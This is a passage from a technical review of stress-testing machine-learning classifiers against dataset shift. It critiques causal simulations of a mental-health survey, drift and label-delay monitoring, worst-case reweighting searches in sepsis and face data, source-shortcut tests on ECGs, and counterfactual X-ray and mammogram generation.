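|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment among people with interference | 80% | 50% | 67% |
| Treatment among the others | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Treatment overall | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| Precision | 80% | 50% | 67% |
| Recall | 80% | 71% | 67% |

The middle column matches the scenario, but the published results look more like the last one. In the middle column, a company could notice the change by counting how many employees seek treatment, without matching them to their predictions. That count stays the same in the last column, so this check would miss the change.

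The survey's wording makes the last column hard to interpret. The question about interference applies only to people with a mental-health condition, according to OpenML's *Mental-Health-in-Tech-Survey* (2022), a public copy of the data. Of the 1,259 respondents, 264 left the question blank, presumably because most of them had no condition. Lafrance and colleagues treat a blank as a separate answer, so part of the link between interference and treatment exists because healthy people have nothing to treat. A loss of faith in therapy would not change that part. A closer test of the scenario would give each answer its own coefficient and lower the treatment rate only among people who report interference.

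### Changing the graph

Lafrance and colleagues repeated the test on three other causal graphs, which they learned with looser settings for the PC algorithm.

| Graph | Significance level | Constraints | Breaking point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | all | about −0.35 |
| Variant A | 0.10 | nothing causes age or gender | about −0.35 |
| Variant B | 0.20 | none | about −0.30 |
| Variant C | 0.20 | treatment causes employer benefits | about −0.40 |

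The constraint in variant C is deliberately implausible, because seeking treatment does not make an employer offer benefits. Lafrance and colleagues take the similar breaking points as evidence that the weakness is in the classifier and does not depend on the details of the simulation.

The four graphs gave breaking points between −0.40 and −0.30, but repeating the test on a single graph gave values from about −0.44 to −0.21, so the four estimates cannot show whether the choice of graph matters. All four graphs must also contain an arrow from interference to treatment, because the test weakens that arrow. They do not include the more worrying alternatives from the previous section, in which treatment affects interference or a hidden condition affects both.

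### Comparison with feature importance

Lafrance and colleagues ran the stress test on the links from the five features with the highest SHAP values. SHAP, a popular method for explaining classifiers, divides each prediction among the input features. A feature's average absolute contribution measures its importance.

| Feature | SHAP value | Breaking point |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with work | 2.06 | −0.28 |
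| Family history of mental illness | 0.34 | none up to −0.5 |
| Knowledge of care options | 0.29 | none up to −0.5 |
| Employer benefits | 0.28 | none up to −0.5 |
| Employer resources for seeking help | 0.23 | none up to −0.5 |

Only one of the five important features caused a failure, so they conclude that the stress test reveals a distinction that SHAP cannot. However, SHAP ranked that feature first, with a value six times that of the next one, so an engineer who had time to watch only one feature would have chosen the right one from SHAP alone. The stress test adds an estimate of how far the link can weaken, which SHAP does not provide.

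The four features without a breaking point could still make the classifier fail. Because δ is relative, halving a weak link is a small change, so a weak link will usually pass the test, but it could also become stronger. If insurers began to pay for therapy, for example, employer benefits might become a major cause of treatment, and the classifier would miss many of the people who newly sought it. The method allows positive values of δ, but these tests only weakened links. They also left out gender and willingness to talk to coworkers, which are direct causes of treatment in the graph.

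### Comparison with shuffled answers

A simpler way to test a classifier's dependence on a feature is to shuffle that feature's values among a growing share of people. This keeps each value as common as before but breaks its connection to everything else about the person. Lafrance and colleagues shuffled the interference answers in 20 steps, up to 100% of people, and compared the results with those from weakening the causal link. At the last step, precision was 0.545 with shuffling and 0.688 with the weaker link. They conclude that shuffling breaks too many connections, and that the causal test produces a different and more realistic kind of failure.

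This comparison sets a complete shuffle against a link at half its original strength. Matching the percentages gives a different picture:

| Share shuffled, or weakening of the link | Precision with shuffling | Precision with the weaker link |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.723 | 0.707 |
| 35% | 0.709 | 0.717 |
| 50% | 0.701 | 0.688 |

All three gaps are within the noise. Shuffling half of the answers is not exactly equivalent to halving a coefficient, but there is no sign in these figures that the classifier fails differently under the two methods.

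Shuffling resembles a pipeline fault that attaches answers to the wrong employees, while weakening the link represents a change in behaviour. Shuffling also breaks the connection between interference and the other inputs, so it can produce combinations of answers that no real person would give. But an analyst can shuffle real test data without a causal graph or fitted equations.

Reweighting real records is another option. *PhysioTRACE* (2026), a stress test for models that analyse physiological recordings, changes the association between the label and a record's provenance (where it came from) while keeping each of them as common as before. Each record's weight is proportional to

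desired frequency of its combination / observed frequency of its combination

Suppose an analyst wants to see the effect of changing the treatment rates in the example from 80% and 20% to 65% and 35%. People with interference and treatment would go from 40% of the sample to 32.5%, so each gets a weight of 0.81. People with interference alone would go from 10% to 17.5%, so each gets a weight of 1.75. The weighted precision is 65%. The method needs real records of every combination, and it changes an association without showing what would cause that change. *PhysioTRACE* also tests a control classifier under the same weights and counts only the performance loss that the two classifiers do not share.

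### Input monitors with nothing to find

Lafrance and colleagues also ran three drift monitors on the simulated data to see whether they would detect the weakening link. The first applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test to each of the three features with the highest SHAP values. The second tracked the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence among the 22 inputs, with an alarm limit of 0.1. The third used principal component analysis (PCA) to compress each person's answers into five numbers, then measured the error in reconstructing the answers from them, which rises when answers occur in unfamiliar combinations.

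The KS tests and the PCA monitor raised no alarms, but the inputs had the same distribution at every step by design. Treatment causes nothing else in the graph, so changing its equation cannot affect any input. Lafrance and colleagues present the absence of alarms as evidence that the stress test exposes a weakness that standard monitors miss, but it provides no information about the monitors' sensitivity.

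In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) prove that a change in the label's mechanism can change P(X) only if the label has effects among the inputs. In their simulations, changing the label's mechanism left the maximum mean discrepancy between old and new inputs flat. Accuracy fell on data from two of their three causal graphs. It held up better on the third, where some inputs were effects of the label and the classifier could rely on them. Accuracy dropped sharply when Barboza and colleagues removed the arrow from the label to one of those effects.

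The input monitors' lack of alarms therefore depends on the assumption that treatment affects no other survey answer. But people may learn about their employer's care options by seeking treatment. Suppose 70% of those who seek treatment know the options, compared with 30% of the others. If the share seeking treatment falls from 50% to 35%, the share who know the options falls from 50% to 44%. A single test on 500 live cases, with a very large reference window, would detect this drop about 77% of the time at the 5% level. Variant C, in which treatment does affect another answer, would have allowed a test of this kind, but Lafrance and colleagues report only its breaking point.

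The Jensen–Shannon monitor exceeded its alarm limit in 14 of the 21 batches, including the one at δ = −0.05, where precision was still 0.777. Lafrance and colleagues call these alarms sporadic and attribute them to sampling noise across 22 features.

Age is a more likely source of the alarms than noise in the survey questions, because it can take many more values and the simulation seems to reproduce it imperfectly. For a question with five possible answers and at least 500 people in each window, chance gives an average divergence of no more than about 0.003, so noise in those questions is an unlikely explanation. No input had drifted, so these were false alarms. The monitor needed a better threshold, because an engineer who saw an alarm in two batches out of three would soon ignore it.

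The KS result also depends on the choice of features. In 9 of the 21 batches, at least one of the 22 inputs had a p-value below 0.05, and in 8 of those 9, that input was age. With a Bonferroni correction for 22 tests, none of the 9 batches would have raised an alarm.

### A race against late labels

Lafrance and colleagues also tested a monitor that uses labels and raises an alarm when precision is more than five percentage points below its baseline of 0.783. They assume the company scores 300 people a day, so each batch of 500 takes about 1.7 days.

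| Label delay | First alarm | Alarms in every batch from |
|---|---|---|
| None | δ = −0.15 | δ = −0.25 |
| One week | δ = −0.25 | δ = −0.35 |
| One month | none | – |
| One year | none | – |

With instant labels, the monitor raised its first alarm well before the stated breaking point of −0.35. Even with a one-week delay, the first alarm came at −0.25. The earliest alarms may have been due to chance, because with about 280 flagged people per batch, precision drops by five points between two batches about 7% of the time when nothing has changed. But with instant labels, the alarm was continuous by −0.25.

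The one-month result is due to the length of the simulation. The 21 batches cover 35 days, so when the last one arrives, a monitor with a one-month delay has labels only up to the third batch, at δ = −0.05, when precision had barely changed. If the simulation had run for another week, the monitor would have received the labels from δ = −0.15 and raised an alarm. The one-year delay is a more serious problem, and Lafrance and colleagues consider it the most realistic for mental-health outcomes.

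The speed of the drift also exaggerates the harm from late labels. Employees' attitudes to therapy are unlikely to change this much in five weeks. If the same weakening took two years, δ would move by only about 0.02 during a one-month delay.

Lafrance and colleagues list their own method in the same table as these monitors and mark it as successful from δ = −0.35 onwards, but the stress test and the monitors perform different tasks. In the stress test the analyst sets δ by hand, so the result would be the same whether or not employees' behaviour later changed. The test can show a company that the classifier would fail if the link weakened by a third, but it cannot detect that the link is weakening.

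### Using a breaking point after deployment

Knowing how weak a causal link can get before the classifier fails can help a company decide what to monitor and how to respond. Lafrance and colleagues suggest checking that the interference question keeps its meaning and considering whether the classifier should use it. A new wording or a different default answer could weaken the recorded link even if employees behave as before. Leest and colleagues point out that a data fault's size is a poor guide to its effect, since losing a whole group of columns may do little harm while a short delay in updating another feature does a lot. Stress-testing each feature could help engineers decide which faults to repair first.

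The company could also prepare a replacement classifier that does not use the fragile feature. Sonna, Momo and Grastien (2026), in *Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity*, trained a small neural network on the same survey without the interference question. Its accuracy was 74%, compared with about 79% for the XGBoost model before any drift. In the stress test, the XGBoost model's accuracy was below 74% in every batch from δ = −0.30 onwards. If the same change did not affect the replacement, switching to it would improve accuracy once the link had weakened by about 30%.

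That estimate is rough because Sonna and colleagues scored their network on all 1,257 respondents in their version of the data, which would include those it was trained on. Its accuracy on new people may be lower. The replacement network would also need its own stress tests, because for 422 of the respondents it predicted would not seek treatment, the prediction could not be guaranteed without knowing their family history.

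To know when to switch, the company has to measure the link in live data. That again requires labels, because the company must find out how many people with interference seek treatment and how many without it do.

The company does not need a label for everyone. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that semi-supervised drift detectors require labels for only some cases, although their methods for choosing those cases can become unreliable when the data or the classifier changes. A random sample avoids that problem. In the example with 80% and 20% treatment rates, suppose the company follows up 200 people, half of whom report interference. It can then estimate β with a margin of error of about 0.65. A 35% weakening would lower β by 0.97 from its original value of 2.77. The sample is large enough to distinguish that drop from no change, but too small to distinguish it reliably from a 20% weakening.

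The company could instead use the same labels to measure precision directly. If both groups move towards the middle, a 35% weakening lowers precision from 80% to 71%. Only the 100 flagged people count towards precision, so its margin of error is about 9 percentage points, as large as the drop. Estimating β is more sensitive here because it also uses the 100 people who were not flagged, and it shows which relationship has changed.

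A lower β would not prove that attitudes to therapy had changed. Barboza and colleagues prove that P(Y|X) can change when a hidden common cause becomes more or less frequent, even if the mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same. The severity of people's conditions could be such a cause, since it may affect both their work and their decision to seek help. Either way, the company would have reason to stop trusting the classifier, but it would need other evidence to explain the change.

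Label delay also limits how soon the company can act. If it takes a year to learn who sought treatment, today's estimate of β describes employees who answered the survey a year ago. A surrogate label, such as a booking with a counselling service, would shorten the wait but would need its own monitoring.

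## Searching over many possible shifts by reweighting data

Lafrance and colleagues weakened the link between interference and treatment because they had imagined employees losing faith in therapy. Such a stress test covers only the scenarios someone thinks of, and it can miss two modest changes that do serious harm together. The alternative is to define a set of possible shifts and search it for the most damaging one. The search can use real labelled cases, so the analyst doesn't have to simulate whole patients or customers. Each shift gives some cases more weight and others less, as in importance weighting, but the target population is hypothetical.

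### Reversing one association

A hypothetical hospital has two units of equal size. The outcome occurs in 80% of patients in unit A and 20% of patients in unit B, so half of all patients have it. A classifier that has learned only this pattern predicts the outcome for everyone in unit A and nobody in unit B, so it is right for 80% of patients.

The hospital wants to know what would happen if it swapped the units' roles and sent sicker patients to unit B. The weight for each kind of case is its new frequency divided by its old one, which is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for cases that become rarer and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for cases that become more common.

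| | Cases | Prediction | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit and outcome agree | 800 | right | 0.25 | 200 |
| Unit and outcome disagree | 200 | wrong | 4 | 800 |

Accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.20. Each unit still has half of the patients, and half of all patients still have the outcome, so the monitors that failed to detect the weakened link in the earlier example would also fail to detect this change.

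Unequal weights make estimates less precise. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.25² + 200 × 4²) ≈ 308

The loss of precision doesn't affect the classifier above, because unit and outcome alone determine whether each of its predictions is right. But if the hospital uses the same weights to test a better classifier, which is right for 80% of patients in every combination of unit and outcome, the margin of error on its accuracy grows from 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points.

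### Searching for the worst subset

In that example the analyst chose the reversal. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, leave the choice of shift to a search, within limits that the analyst sets. The analyst sorts the variables into three groups: those whose distribution must stay fixed (Z), those that may move (W), and the rest (V). The joint distribution then splits into

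P(V | W, Z) P(W | Z) P(Z)

and the search may change only the middle factor. If Z is empty and W contains all the inputs, this is ordinary covariate shift. If W is whether a doctor ordered a blood test, and Z is the patient's disease and demographics, the search covers changes in how doctors order tests.

The search looks for the subset of cases with the highest average loss:

worst loss = max over h of E[h(W, Z) μ(W, Z)] / (1 − α), with E[h(W, Z) | Z] = 1 − α

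Here μ(W, Z) is the classifier's average loss on cases with given values of W and Z, and h, between 0 and 1, is the share of those cases that the subset keeps. The analyst chooses 1 − α, the share of all cases to keep. The condition on the right requires the subset to keep this same share at every value of Z, so the distribution of the fixed variables Z does not change. The size limit also means that no case can get a weight above 1/(1 − α).

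In the two-unit hospital, suppose the outcome stays fixed and the unit can shift. If the subset keeps half of the cases, the largest weight is 2, and the search can raise the share of patients whose unit and outcome disagree from 20% to 40%, which lowers accuracy to 60%. If it keeps a quarter, the largest weight is 4, and the worst case is the full reversal, which lowers accuracy to 20%. If it keeps a fifth or less, accuracy can fall to zero.

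With two yes-or-no variables, this can be done by counting. With many variables, the method has to estimate μ and, for each value of Z, the cut-off above which a case belongs to the worst subset. Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate both with machine learning models fitted on one part of the data, then use the actual losses in another part to correct the bias. The result has a valid confidence interval if these estimates improve fast enough with more data. The interval widens as the subset shrinks, so testing severe shifts requires large datasets.

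### What the causal graph contributes

The search can run with any choice of which variables may shift and which stay fixed, but the causal graph determines whether the resulting shift could actually happen. In one test of a diagnostic model, Subbaswamy and colleagues let all the inputs vary and searched for the 60% of patients on whom the model performed worst. The age distribution of that subset was very different from that of the full dataset. When they let only test orders vary, the age distribution stayed the same, as it should if the hospital's patients have not changed.

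A shift in P(W|Z) provably corresponds to a real change in how W comes about if there are no hidden common causes and Z contains every variable that is not an effect of W. If there are hidden common causes, one can still use a causal graph that marks them to identify a suitable Z.

If Z leaves out a cause of W, reweighting can also change how common that cause is. In the sepsis experiment, test orders depend only on sepsis, age and sex, but doctors probably also order tests because of a fever. If so, giving more weight to tested patients also makes fever more common in the reweighted data, although a new ordering policy cannot change anyone's temperature.

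### A check against a second hospital

The sepsis experiment used records of 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, of which 10,000 served as the evaluation data. Doctors there ordered a lactate test for 11% of patients. At a second hospital in the same network, with patients of similar age and sex, doctors ordered the test for 23%. The worst subset containing 39% of the first hospital's cases had the same 23% ordering rate. The model's actual accuracy at the second hospital roughly equaled its estimated accuracy on this subset and was well within the 95% confidence interval.

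This is encouraging, since few stress tests are compared with a real shift. But this is only one comparison, and Subbaswamy and colleagues needed the second hospital's ordering rate to know which subset to look at. The two hospitals also differed in other ways. Sepsis was more common at the second (2.8% of patients against 2.1%), which could account for some of the fall in accuracy.

Accuracy is also a poor measure for such a rare disease. The search held disease status fixed, so sepsis was equally common in every subset. A model that never flagged anyone would have been about 98% accurate in all of them and would have looked perfectly robust. This weakens the paper's conclusion that the model is safe relative to standard care, which was based on the model being more accurate than qSOFA, a simple bedside score, on every subset. A search for the lowest recall would have been more informative.

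A description of the worst subsets may be more useful than the model's accuracy on them. As the subsets got smaller, the correlation between sepsis and test orders weakened. The model had learned to use test orders as a sign of a worried doctor, so it should do worse at hospitals that test nearly everyone. Subbaswamy and colleagues also tested a second model, trained to be stable under changes in test ordering. Its advantage over the first model grew as the subsets shrank and was statistically significant once they held 10% of cases or fewer.

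### Shifting the parameters of a mechanism

A cap on the weights limits the size of a shift but not its form. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, give the analyst control over both. For a yes-or-no variable W with causes Z, let η(Z) be the log-odds that W is "yes". The shifted mechanism is

P_δ(W = 1 | Z) = σ(η(Z) + s(Z; δ))

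where σ converts log-odds to a probability and s is a function that the analyst chooses. Setting s = δ raises or lowers testing for everyone. Setting s = δ₀ for healthy patients and δ₁ for sick ones lets the two groups change separately. A *parametric robustness set* contains all the distributions that result from allowed values of δ, and the search looks for the highest average loss among them:

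max E_δ[loss], with ‖δ‖ ≤ λ

‖δ‖ is the overall size of the shifts (the square root of the sum of their squares), and λ is the limit on that size. The method can shift several mechanisms at once and needs a model of only those mechanisms, whereas the survey simulation needed an equation for every variable. For yes-or-no and categorical variables, η can be any function of the causes. Continuous variables must follow one of a family of standard distributions, such as the normal.

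The analyst could compute the loss for each δ by reweighting, but searching this way is slow and unreliable when δ has many components. Thams and colleagues instead approximate the loss near the original data by a quadratic function:

E_δ[loss] ≈ E[loss] + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ

The gradient g gives the slope of the loss in each direction, and the matrix H gives its curvature. Both are calculated from the original data without weights. For a uniform shift in one variable, g is the average covariance between the loss and that variable among cases where the variable's causes have the same values. For example, if a classifier makes more errors on tested patients than on untested patients with the same disease status, its loss will rise as testing becomes more common. Standard algorithms can quickly maximize a quadratic function within a limit on ‖δ‖, even when the function has several peaks.

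The approximation gets worse as the shift grows. In the two-unit hospital, if the log-odds of being in the unit that matches the outcome fall by t, the true accuracy is σ(1.39 − t) and the approximation is 0.8 − 0.16t − 0.048t².

| Shift t | True accuracy | Quadratic approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 2.77 (full reversal) | 0.20 | −0.01 |

For small shifts the approximation is excellent, but for the full reversal it gives an impossible negative accuracy.

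### Results on generated faces

Thams and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that predicts gender from images of faces. They generated the images from nine attributes with a known causal graph, so they could create new images under any shift and measure the classifier's true accuracy. The search could change the mechanisms of eight attributes, such as baldness and glasses, through 31 parameters. It used 1,000 labelled images, and they repeated it 100 times.

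With λ = 2, the shifts found by the quadratic approximation reduced average accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%. A direct search over reweighted data took about 200 times as long and found less damaging shifts in 96 of the 100 runs. In a typical run, the worst shift made baldness more common among older women (from 4.7% to 10.9%) and lipstick less common among young women (from 92.4% to 86.8%). Both changes are small, and the classifier's accuracy was lower under this shift than under any of 400 random shifts of the same size.

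Larger limits exposed weaknesses in both searches:

| | λ = 2 | λ = 6 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shift found by quadratic approximation** | | | |
| True accuracy | 0.874 | 0.736 | 0.648 |
| Estimate from the approximation | 0.863 | 0.711 | 0.466 |
| Estimate from reweighting | 0.863 | 0.715 | 0.625 |
| **Shift found by reweighting** | | | |
| True accuracy | 0.889 | 0.746 | 0.596 |
| Estimate from reweighting | 0.821 | 0.463 | 0.130 |

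The last row shows the danger of using the same noisy estimate to choose a shift and to measure its harm. Among many candidates, the search tends to pick one whose harm the noise exaggerates. At λ = 10, the search estimated an accuracy of 13% when the true accuracy was 60%. The most reliable procedure found the shift with the quadratic approximation and then estimated its effect by reweighting. Its estimates were off by one to two percentage points on average.

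Even that procedure may not find the worst case. At λ = 10, the reweighting search found shifts that were actually more damaging (0.596 against 0.648), even though its estimates were wildly off. Because the faces came from a generator with a known causal graph, the experiment tests the calculation but not whether real photographs would shift in these ways.

### Testing whether a classifier relies on the data source

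*PhysioTRACE*, published in September 2026, applies the reversal from the two-unit example instead of searching over many shifts. It uses recordings of the brain and heart, with the data source in place of the unit. Each classifier consists of a large pretrained model, which turns a recording into a list of numbers, and a small linear classifier, which makes a diagnosis from that list.

The researchers train one linear classifier on data in which source and diagnosis are associated, and a control on the same data with weights that remove the association. They then measure

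G = (fall in AUROC of the exposed classifier) − (fall in AUROC of the control)

when the association in the test data reverses.

In the first test, the researchers planted a shortcut. Brain recordings measure voltage relative to a reference point on the head, and software can recompute a recording for a different reference. The researchers produced three versions of each recording and trained the exposed classifier on data in which one reference tended to accompany an abnormal diagnosis. On 185 test recordings, the exposed classifier's AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.611 when the association reversed, while the control's stayed at 0.774. Changing only the reference changed the exposed classifier's diagnosis for 44.5% of the recordings, compared with 13.8% for the control. The test can therefore detect a strong shortcut.

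The second test used 8,888 electrocardiograms (ECGs) from two devices at one site. About 82% of the recordings from one device were normal, compared with 29% from the other. The researchers tested two pretrained models, ECGFounder and CLEF-Small. They also tried a remedy that removes from each list of numbers the one direction that best separates the two devices among patients with the same diagnosis.

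| | ECGFounder | CLEF-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed classifier's AUROC, original → reversed | 0.943 → 0.878 | 0.903 → 0.790 |
| Control's AUROC, original → reversed | 0.936 → 0.895 | 0.884 → 0.831 |
| G (computed before rounding) | 0.023 | 0.060 |
| G after the remedy | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| Change in control's AUROC with no association | −0.004 | −0.039 |

Without the control, an analyst would have blamed the shortcut for the whole 0.065 fall with ECGFounder, which is nearly three times the excess. The researchers accepted the remedy for ECGFounder but rejected it for CLEF-Small, where it reduced performance by far more than the 0.01 they had decided to tolerate. G was only 0.00007 for a different pair of devices, whose patients had almost the same mix of diagnoses, so the test does not always find a shortcut.

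A simpler check tests whether a second classifier can identify the device from the pretrained model's output. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the second classifier identified the device more easily from ECGFounder's output (AUROC 0.96) than from CLEF-Small's (0.90), yet CLEF-Small was more vulnerable. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a model's output can contain information about the source without the diagnosis depending on it to the same degree.

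The ECG results do not show that the hardware caused the problem, because the devices were used in different years and on different patients. A classifier given only age, sex and year of recording, without the ECG, had a G of 0.061. When the researchers kept only recordings with a human-validated diagnosis, ECGFounder's G shrank to 0.002, below their threshold of 0.01 for a meaningful effect. That subset is too small to confirm or overturn the main result, with as few as seven recordings for one combination of device and diagnosis.

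### Cases that nobody has recorded

Like importance weighting, these methods need overlap, meaning that the existing data must include the kinds of cases that would occur after the shift. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that an emergency department's records cannot be used to assess how a model will perform in intensive care. Reweighting cannot simulate most pipeline faults for the same reason. If a failed database join could set heart rates to zero, but no past record contains that error, no set of weights will produce it, so an engineer has to edit the data to test the fault.

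Rare cases cause a milder form of the problem, and the stronger a shortcut is in the data, the fewer cases there are to test for it. In the ECG test, the five test groups averaged about 1,800 recordings each, but the reversed weights reduced the effective sample size to 756 in the worst group, which is still workable. If unit and outcome agreed in 99.5% of the hospital's 1,000 cases instead of 80%, the reversal would give each of the five exceptions a weight of 199, and the effective sample size would be about five.

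### Choosing which shifts to allow

The most damaging shift in a set may be absurd. Thams and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated disease that affects half of all patients. Doctors order a test for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones, and a model that uses both the order and the result is 75% accurate. Three sets of permitted changes give very different answers:

| Permitted change in testing | Worst case | Accuracy |
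|---|---|---|
| Any change | All healthy patients tested, no sick ones | 16% |
| Any overall change, but a limited change in the gap between sick and healthy | Nobody tested | 50% |
| The same change in log-odds for everyone, lowering the testing rate by at most 20 points | Testing falls from 50% to 30% | 69% |

The method of Subbaswamy and colleagues protects less against absurd answers. In this example, its worst case is the one in the first row whenever the subset contains less than 27% of the cases, and the analyst cannot tell this from the 27% figure.

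Thams and colleagues suggest showing experts the worst shift along with its estimated loss, and narrowing the set of shifts if that one is unrealistic. This makes the result more relevant, but it lets a developer keep narrowing the set until the accuracy looks acceptable. Experts could prevent this by judging the shift before they see the accuracy.

Past variation can also help set the limit. The two hospitals in the sepsis experiment ordered lactate tests for 11% and 23% of patients, a difference of about 0.9 in log-odds. A search limited to smaller shifts would exclude a difference already seen within one hospital network.

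A single λ for many parameters is harder to interpret. A shift of 1 in log-odds raises a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 1% to only 2.7%. With 31 parameters, as in the face experiment, λ = 2 allows each to shift by only about 0.36 if they all shift equally. With two parameters, the same λ would allow a much larger shift in each.

The choice of which mechanisms to shift matters more than any of these numbers. A sepsis model could pass a search over test-ordering policies at every shift size and still fail as the Michigan alert did in April 2020, because that search doesn't change the mechanism that produces fever.

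## Stress tests with generated medical images

A hospital about to replace its X-ray machine has no labelled images from the new one, and reweighting its old images cannot produce any. It could instead alter the old images to resemble the new machine's. Engineers often do this with simple edits, such as raising the brightness or adding blur, but a different scanner changes thousands of pixels together, in ways that depend on its hardware, calibration and processing software. Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) argue in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* that handcrafted edits cannot realistically reproduce these effects. In the Spanish X-ray collection they used, one manufacturer's images sometimes had printed text and the other's did not, a difference that adjusting brightness cannot reproduce.

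Simple edits can also make a classifier look better than it is, because developers often use the same edits during training. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) replaces these edits with a generator, a neural network that has learned from real images how each scanner's pictures look.

### Redrawing a patient's image

The generator produces *counterfactual* images. A counterfactual image is an estimate of how the same patient's image would have looked if one attribute, such as the scanner, had been different. The method is a deep structural causal model, meaning a structural causal model in which a neural network serves as the equation for the image. It works as follows:

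1. An encoder infers a set of latent variables from the image and its recorded attributes. These numbers stand for everything else that shaped the image, such as the patient's anatomy, and act as the noise term in the image's equation.
2. The analyst changes the scanner or the patient's recorded sex.
3. A decoder draws a new image from the new attribute and the same latent variables.
4. The classifier scores the new image, and the analyst compares the result with the original label.

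Write x for the original image, z for the latent variables, a and a′ for the old and new attributes, and μ for the decoder's prediction of each pixel. In the version that Roschewitz and colleagues describe, which fixes the size of the pixel noise, the new image is

x′ = x + μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a)

If a pixel has a brightness of 120, and the decoder predicts 115 for the old scanner and 135 for the new one, the pixel's new brightness is 140. Details that the decoder fails to reproduce carry over unchanged. This helps preserve the patient's anatomy, but it may also preserve some of the old scanner's fine texture.

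Stammel and colleagues assume a very small causal graph. For X-rays it is

scanner → image ← recorded sex

and for mammograms it is just scanner → image. Disease is not in the graph, so the generator can learn from images without diagnoses.

The causal model has so few arrows that it does little more than an image editor with a scanner setting. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) distinguishes editing one attribute while holding the others fixed from letting the change spread along a causal graph. In this model the two give the same result, because neither scanner nor sex affects any other attribute. The graph matters more in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023), where age causes pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), so making a patient older can also give them the disease.

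### Simulated and real changes in performance

Stammel and colleagues tested the method on pneumonia detection and breast density classification. For pneumonia, they used PadChest, the Spanish X-ray collection, which has images from Philips and IDC scanners. For breast density, the classifiers sorted mammograms from EMBED, an American collection, into four categories. They trained three classifier architectures, each from three random seeds.

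Stammel and colleagues trained each X-ray classifier on one group of patients, such as those scanned on one make of machine or those of one recorded sex. They then measured its performance on generated images that imitated the other group and on real images from that group. They trained all the mammography classifiers on images from one scanner model and tested them on three others. They matched the real X-rays to the training group on pneumonia status and age, and the real mammograms on breast density.

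The table compares simulated and real changes in performance. The errors are in average precision (precision averaged over the range of recall) for X-rays and in AUROC for mammograms.

| Change | Correlation, generated images | Correlation, best simple edit | Direction correct | Average error, by target group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, X-rays | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% | 0.017–0.032 |
| Recorded sex, X-rays | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% | 0.011–0.013 |
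| Both, X-rays | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% | 0.003–0.032 |
| Scanner, mammograms | 0.69 | lower | 96% | 0.003–0.031 |

The generated images also had smaller errors than every simple edit in nine of the 11 target groups. The exceptions were X-rays from IDC scanners, where blurring had a slightly smaller error (0.031 against 0.032), and mammograms from the Lorad scanner.

Tests with generated images could predict the direction of a change in performance correctly but get its size wrong. For the Senograph 2000D mammography scanner, their average error was 0.031, barely better than the 0.033 of the best simple edit. Since the simple edits predicted almost no change, the generated images must have missed most of the real fall. A hospital that used the simulated figure to decide whether the new scanner was acceptable could have been badly misled.

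### Eighteen classifiers but two scanner changes

The correlation of 0.93 doesn't show that the test can tell apart classifiers moved to the same kind of images. Nine of the 18 classifiers were moved to Philips images, where performance fell, and nine to IDC images, where it rose. A test that predicted only these two directions correctly could produce a high correlation.

Kendall's τ, which Stammel and colleagues also report, helps to check this. It compares how two measures rank every pair of classifiers:

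τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The 18 classifiers form 153 pairs, of which 81 contain one classifier from each group. If the test ranked those 81 pairs correctly and the other 72 at chance, τ would be 81/153 ≈ 0.53, slightly above the reported 0.49. The result therefore gives a hospital no evidence that the test would pick the best of several classifiers for one new X-ray scanner.

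For recorded sex, however, τ was 0.70, more than the difference between the two groups could produce alone, so the test must have ranked classifiers within the groups better than chance. The same is true of the combined changes, where τ was 0.83 and differences between groups could account for at most 0.77.

The simple edits were also a weak baseline. They contain no information about the target scanner, so they were unlikely to predict that one move would help and the other would hurt, whereas the generator had learned from real images of both scanners. A hospital with unlabelled images from the new scanner could instead use the confidence-based accuracy estimates described earlier, but Stammel and colleagues did not compare their method with those.

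The generator was trained on images from the target groups, so the results provide no evidence about scanners missing from its training data. They do support using generated images when a hospital has many images from a scanner but too few diagnoses to test a classifier on them directly.

The 18 results are not independent confirmations, because the classifiers share architectures, training procedures and test images. Stammel and colleagues give no p-values for this reason. The X-ray experiments cover two scanner changes and the mammography experiments three. Some of the real comparison groups also had few positive cases, with as few as 54 cases of pneumonia.

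Matching the groups removed another difference that a hospital would face, in how common pneumonia is. Before matching, about 6% of the test images in one scanner group showed pneumonia, compared with 2% in the other. As in the earlier cough example, this difference would change a classifier's precision even if the scanners were identical. The stress test also cannot simulate a change in how radiologists label images, because every generated image keeps its original label.

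### What the generator changes and what it keeps

The test is valid only if the generator changes the scanner's effects without changing the signs of disease. Roschewitz and colleagues checked the first condition on the same two collections, using a similar generator. Their altered images fooled a classifier that identifies scanners 94% of the time for X-rays and 77% for mammograms. The lower figure may help explain why Stammel and colleagues underestimated some of the changes in mammography.

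Fooling one classifier is weak evidence that a difference between images has been removed, though. *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score* (2026) examines software that tries to remove the differences between brain scans from different hospitals. For one such program, an existing classifier identified the original hospital with a balanced accuracy of only 0.21, but five classifiers with more thorough training scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the same images.

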